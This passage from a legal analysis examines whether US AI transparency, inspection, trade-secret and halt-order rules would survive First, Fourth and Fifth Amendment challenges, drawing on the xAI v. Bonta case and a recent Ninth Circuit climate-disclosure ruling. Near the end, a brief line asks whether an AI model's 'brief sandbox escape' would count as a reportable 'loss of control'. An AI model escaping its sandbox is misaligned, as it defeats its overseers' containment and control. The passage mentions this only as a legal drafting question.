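The Ninth Circuit went further in two cases in 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism, because the reports would reveal the companies' opinions on contested subjects. A few weeks earlier, it had blocked a requirement that online services write assessments of how their products might expose children to harmful content. Those assessments were for state officials, not the public, so a developer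 could object even to confidential risk reports.

The closest guide to AI risk reports is now a climate case that the same court decided on 9 November 2026. One California law requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and another requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. As Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains, the court let the state demand figures for a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys, treating these as commercial speech, which gets less protection. It found that the state probably could not require estimates of suppliers' and customers' emissions, or the climate-risk reports, which call for predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, and either side may still ask for a rehearing, according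 to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

A developer that has to publish that its model helped 12 of 40 novices complete a laboratory procedure is disclosing a fact about its own product, much as a company does when it reports its own emissions. If the developer also has to publish its view of how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe, the requirement starts to resemble the climate-risk reports. The FRONTIER Act's transparency report could contain both kinds of statement, because it would include each catastrophic-risk assessment that a developer carries out under its framework, along with the results.

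AI laws have some advantages over the climate laws. A risk assessment concerns the developer's own product, and customers can use the assessment to decide whether to buy. Preventing mass deaths is also about as strong a reason as a government can have. But in the climate ruling, the court faulted California for offering no relevant evidence that reports on suppliers' emissions would reduce them. A legislature that wants AI risk reports to survive a court challenge should collect evidence that they change what developers do.

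The court also suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of demanding climate-risk reports. Applied to AI, this reasoning favours stricter regulation. A law requiring a developer to run a test or install a safeguard mostly governs conduct, so it is easier to defend under the First Amendment than a law requiring the developer to publish its opinion of the danger.

The FRONTIER Act's compliance audits and verifiers' assessments raise a further difficulty because a developer would have to post someone else's criticism on its own website. Congress could instead let the Under Secretary publish the reports, so that the government would be speaking for itself and the developer would only have to supply the facts.

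### xAI's challenge to California

The first important test of an AI transparency law is already in the Ninth Circuit. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires generative AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued about two days before the law took effect, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in a 55-page complaint, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*.

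On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case continued, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes his reasoning that the training data summaries were commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model or rely on its output. xAI appealed. As far as public reports show, the Ninth Circuit had not ruled by early December.

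Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, could undo other transparency laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against the government, sided with California. Its brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that large companies control what the public can learn about their systems and that disclosure laws can break that monopoly.

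Both sides can draw on November's climate ruling. California can argue that a list of datasets states historical facts, like a factory's emissions last year. xAI can reply that much of the data came from other people, like emissions from a company's suppliers. California seems to have the better argument, because the developer chose the data and knows what it used.

Nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. A developer that wanted to sue would have a reason to wait for the xAI ruling.

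### Inspections

In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that let police inspect hotels' guest records on demand. A hotelier who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court held that hoteliers must have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, before they are punished for refusing. The Court recognised an exception for closely regulated industries, but counted only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard.

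Frontier AI would be hard to add to that list now because it has so little history of regulation. But the Court noted that hotels pose no clear and significant risk to the public, which suggests that a dangerous industry might qualify one day. A supervisor doesn't need the exception for most of its work. It can demand documents with a subpoena, which the developer may contest in court. For a surprise visit, it can get a warrant without evidence of a violation by showing that it chose the company under a neutral inspection plan, a method the Court approved for workplace inspectors in 1978.

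The FRONTIER Act mostly leaves inspection to private verifiers, but the Fourth Amendment may still apply. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules had encouraged them, though it upheld the tests. A very large developer would have to give its verifier access to records, staff and systems on request, or risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. It could argue that it can't safely object, since the penalties might keep growing while it waited for a judge. Congress could fix this by pausing the daily penalties during a good-faith challenge. The developer's right to choose its own verifier also weakens the objection, because it makes the developer look more like the verifier's client than the target of a search.

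### Trade secrets

If a supervisor publishes a developer's trade secrets, the government may owe the developer compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the EPA research on its pesticides. For part of the 1970s, the law guaranteed the confidentiality of such research, so disclosing research submitted in that period could be a taking of property. Monsanto had no claim over research it submitted after Congress changed the rules in 1978, because it knew the new terms and still chose to seek permission to sell its products.

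Congress can therefore reduce the risk by stating in advance what the supervisor will disclose. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Court said the government can't treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a special favour and demand property in return. It distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A frontier model that can help make weapons seems more like the pesticides, but a chatbot covered by a general law on training data might be more like the raisins, which would help xAI. It also helps xAI that AB 2013 covers systems released as far back as 2022, before their developers could have known its terms.

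Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face. A high-level summary may reveal no secret, and a company that claims otherwise has to explain what the secret is without disclosing it.

The July FRONTIER Act protects developers' secrets fairly well. Developers could redact them from public reports, and verifiers' reports held by the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. That exemption doesn't cover incident reports or the quarterly summaries of internal risks, for which developers would have to rely on the general exemption for confidential business information. The bill also lets the Under Secretary decide that a redaction in a verifier's report is too broad, but doesn't specify whether the developer gets a hearing before the passage becomes public. The developer should get one,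 because a court can't undo the disclosure afterward.

### Stopping a model before the hearing

The government must normally give a business notice and a hearing before stopping it from using its property, but it can sometimes act first, as New York did when it suspended a racehorse trainer's licence. The closest precedent for an AI halt order is *Hodel* (1981), which concerned a law that let inspectors stop surface mining immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The Supreme Court upheld the power because the mine operator could get a quick hearing afterwards.

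How soon the review must happen depends on the circumstances. Under the mining law, officials had five days to answer a request for temporary relief. In a 1988 case, the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a bank president whom regulators had suspended, but a grand jury outside the agency had already looked at the evidence and indicted him.

The FRONTIER Act would require a decision within 30 days of a developer's request for a hearing, which would probably satisfy a court when the danger is real. A developer would have a stronger objection if the Secretary acted without warning on thin evidence and then ruled on the same order. Under a 1975 decision, combining those roles isn't automatically unconstitutional, but a developer could still try to prove actual bias. Congress could adopt the five-day rule from mining and let someone outside the Secretary's office hear the request. A warning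 from a private verifier would also help the government, as the indictment did in the bank case.

Due process also requires fair notice of what the law forbids. In 2012 the Court set aside FCC sanctions against two television networks because the commission had changed its indecency policy after the broadcasts. The July bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer fined for not reporting one could argue that it had no notice that a brief sandbox escape counted. The Under Secretary could prevent that argument by publishing examples before the reporting duty takes effect.

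In the table, "settled" means that a Supreme Court decision largely answers the point. The rest is prediction.

| Power | Strongest objection | Likely answer | Status | Drafting choice that reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding fine by the agency for a false report | Right to a jury | The developer wins | Settled for securities fraud; prediction for AI | Collect fines in court, or make them non-binding |
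| Binding fine by the agency for a skipped test | Right to a jury | The agency may win | Prediction | Same |
| Licence or halt order | Prior restraint on speech | The government wins if it targets a dangerous function | Prediction | Narrow safety standards and fast court review |
| Halt order against a critic | Retaliation for speech | The developer wins if it proves the motive | Settled | Let courts hear any constitutional claim at once |
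| Published test results | Compelled speech | The government probably wins | Prediction | Ask for facts about the developer's own model |
| Published risk forecasts | Compelled opinion | Could go either way | Prediction | Let the supervisor publish its own assessment |
| Inspection on demand | Unreasonable search | The developer wins unless it can object first | Settled for ordinary businesses | Subpoenas, warrants and a pause in daily penalties |
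| Publication of trade secrets | Taking of property | The government wins if it gave clear terms in advance | Settled for pesticides; prediction for AI | State the terms early and allow redactions |
| Halt order before a hearing | Denial of due process | The government wins in a real emergency | Settled in principle; the time limit is a prediction | A decision on temporary relief within five days |
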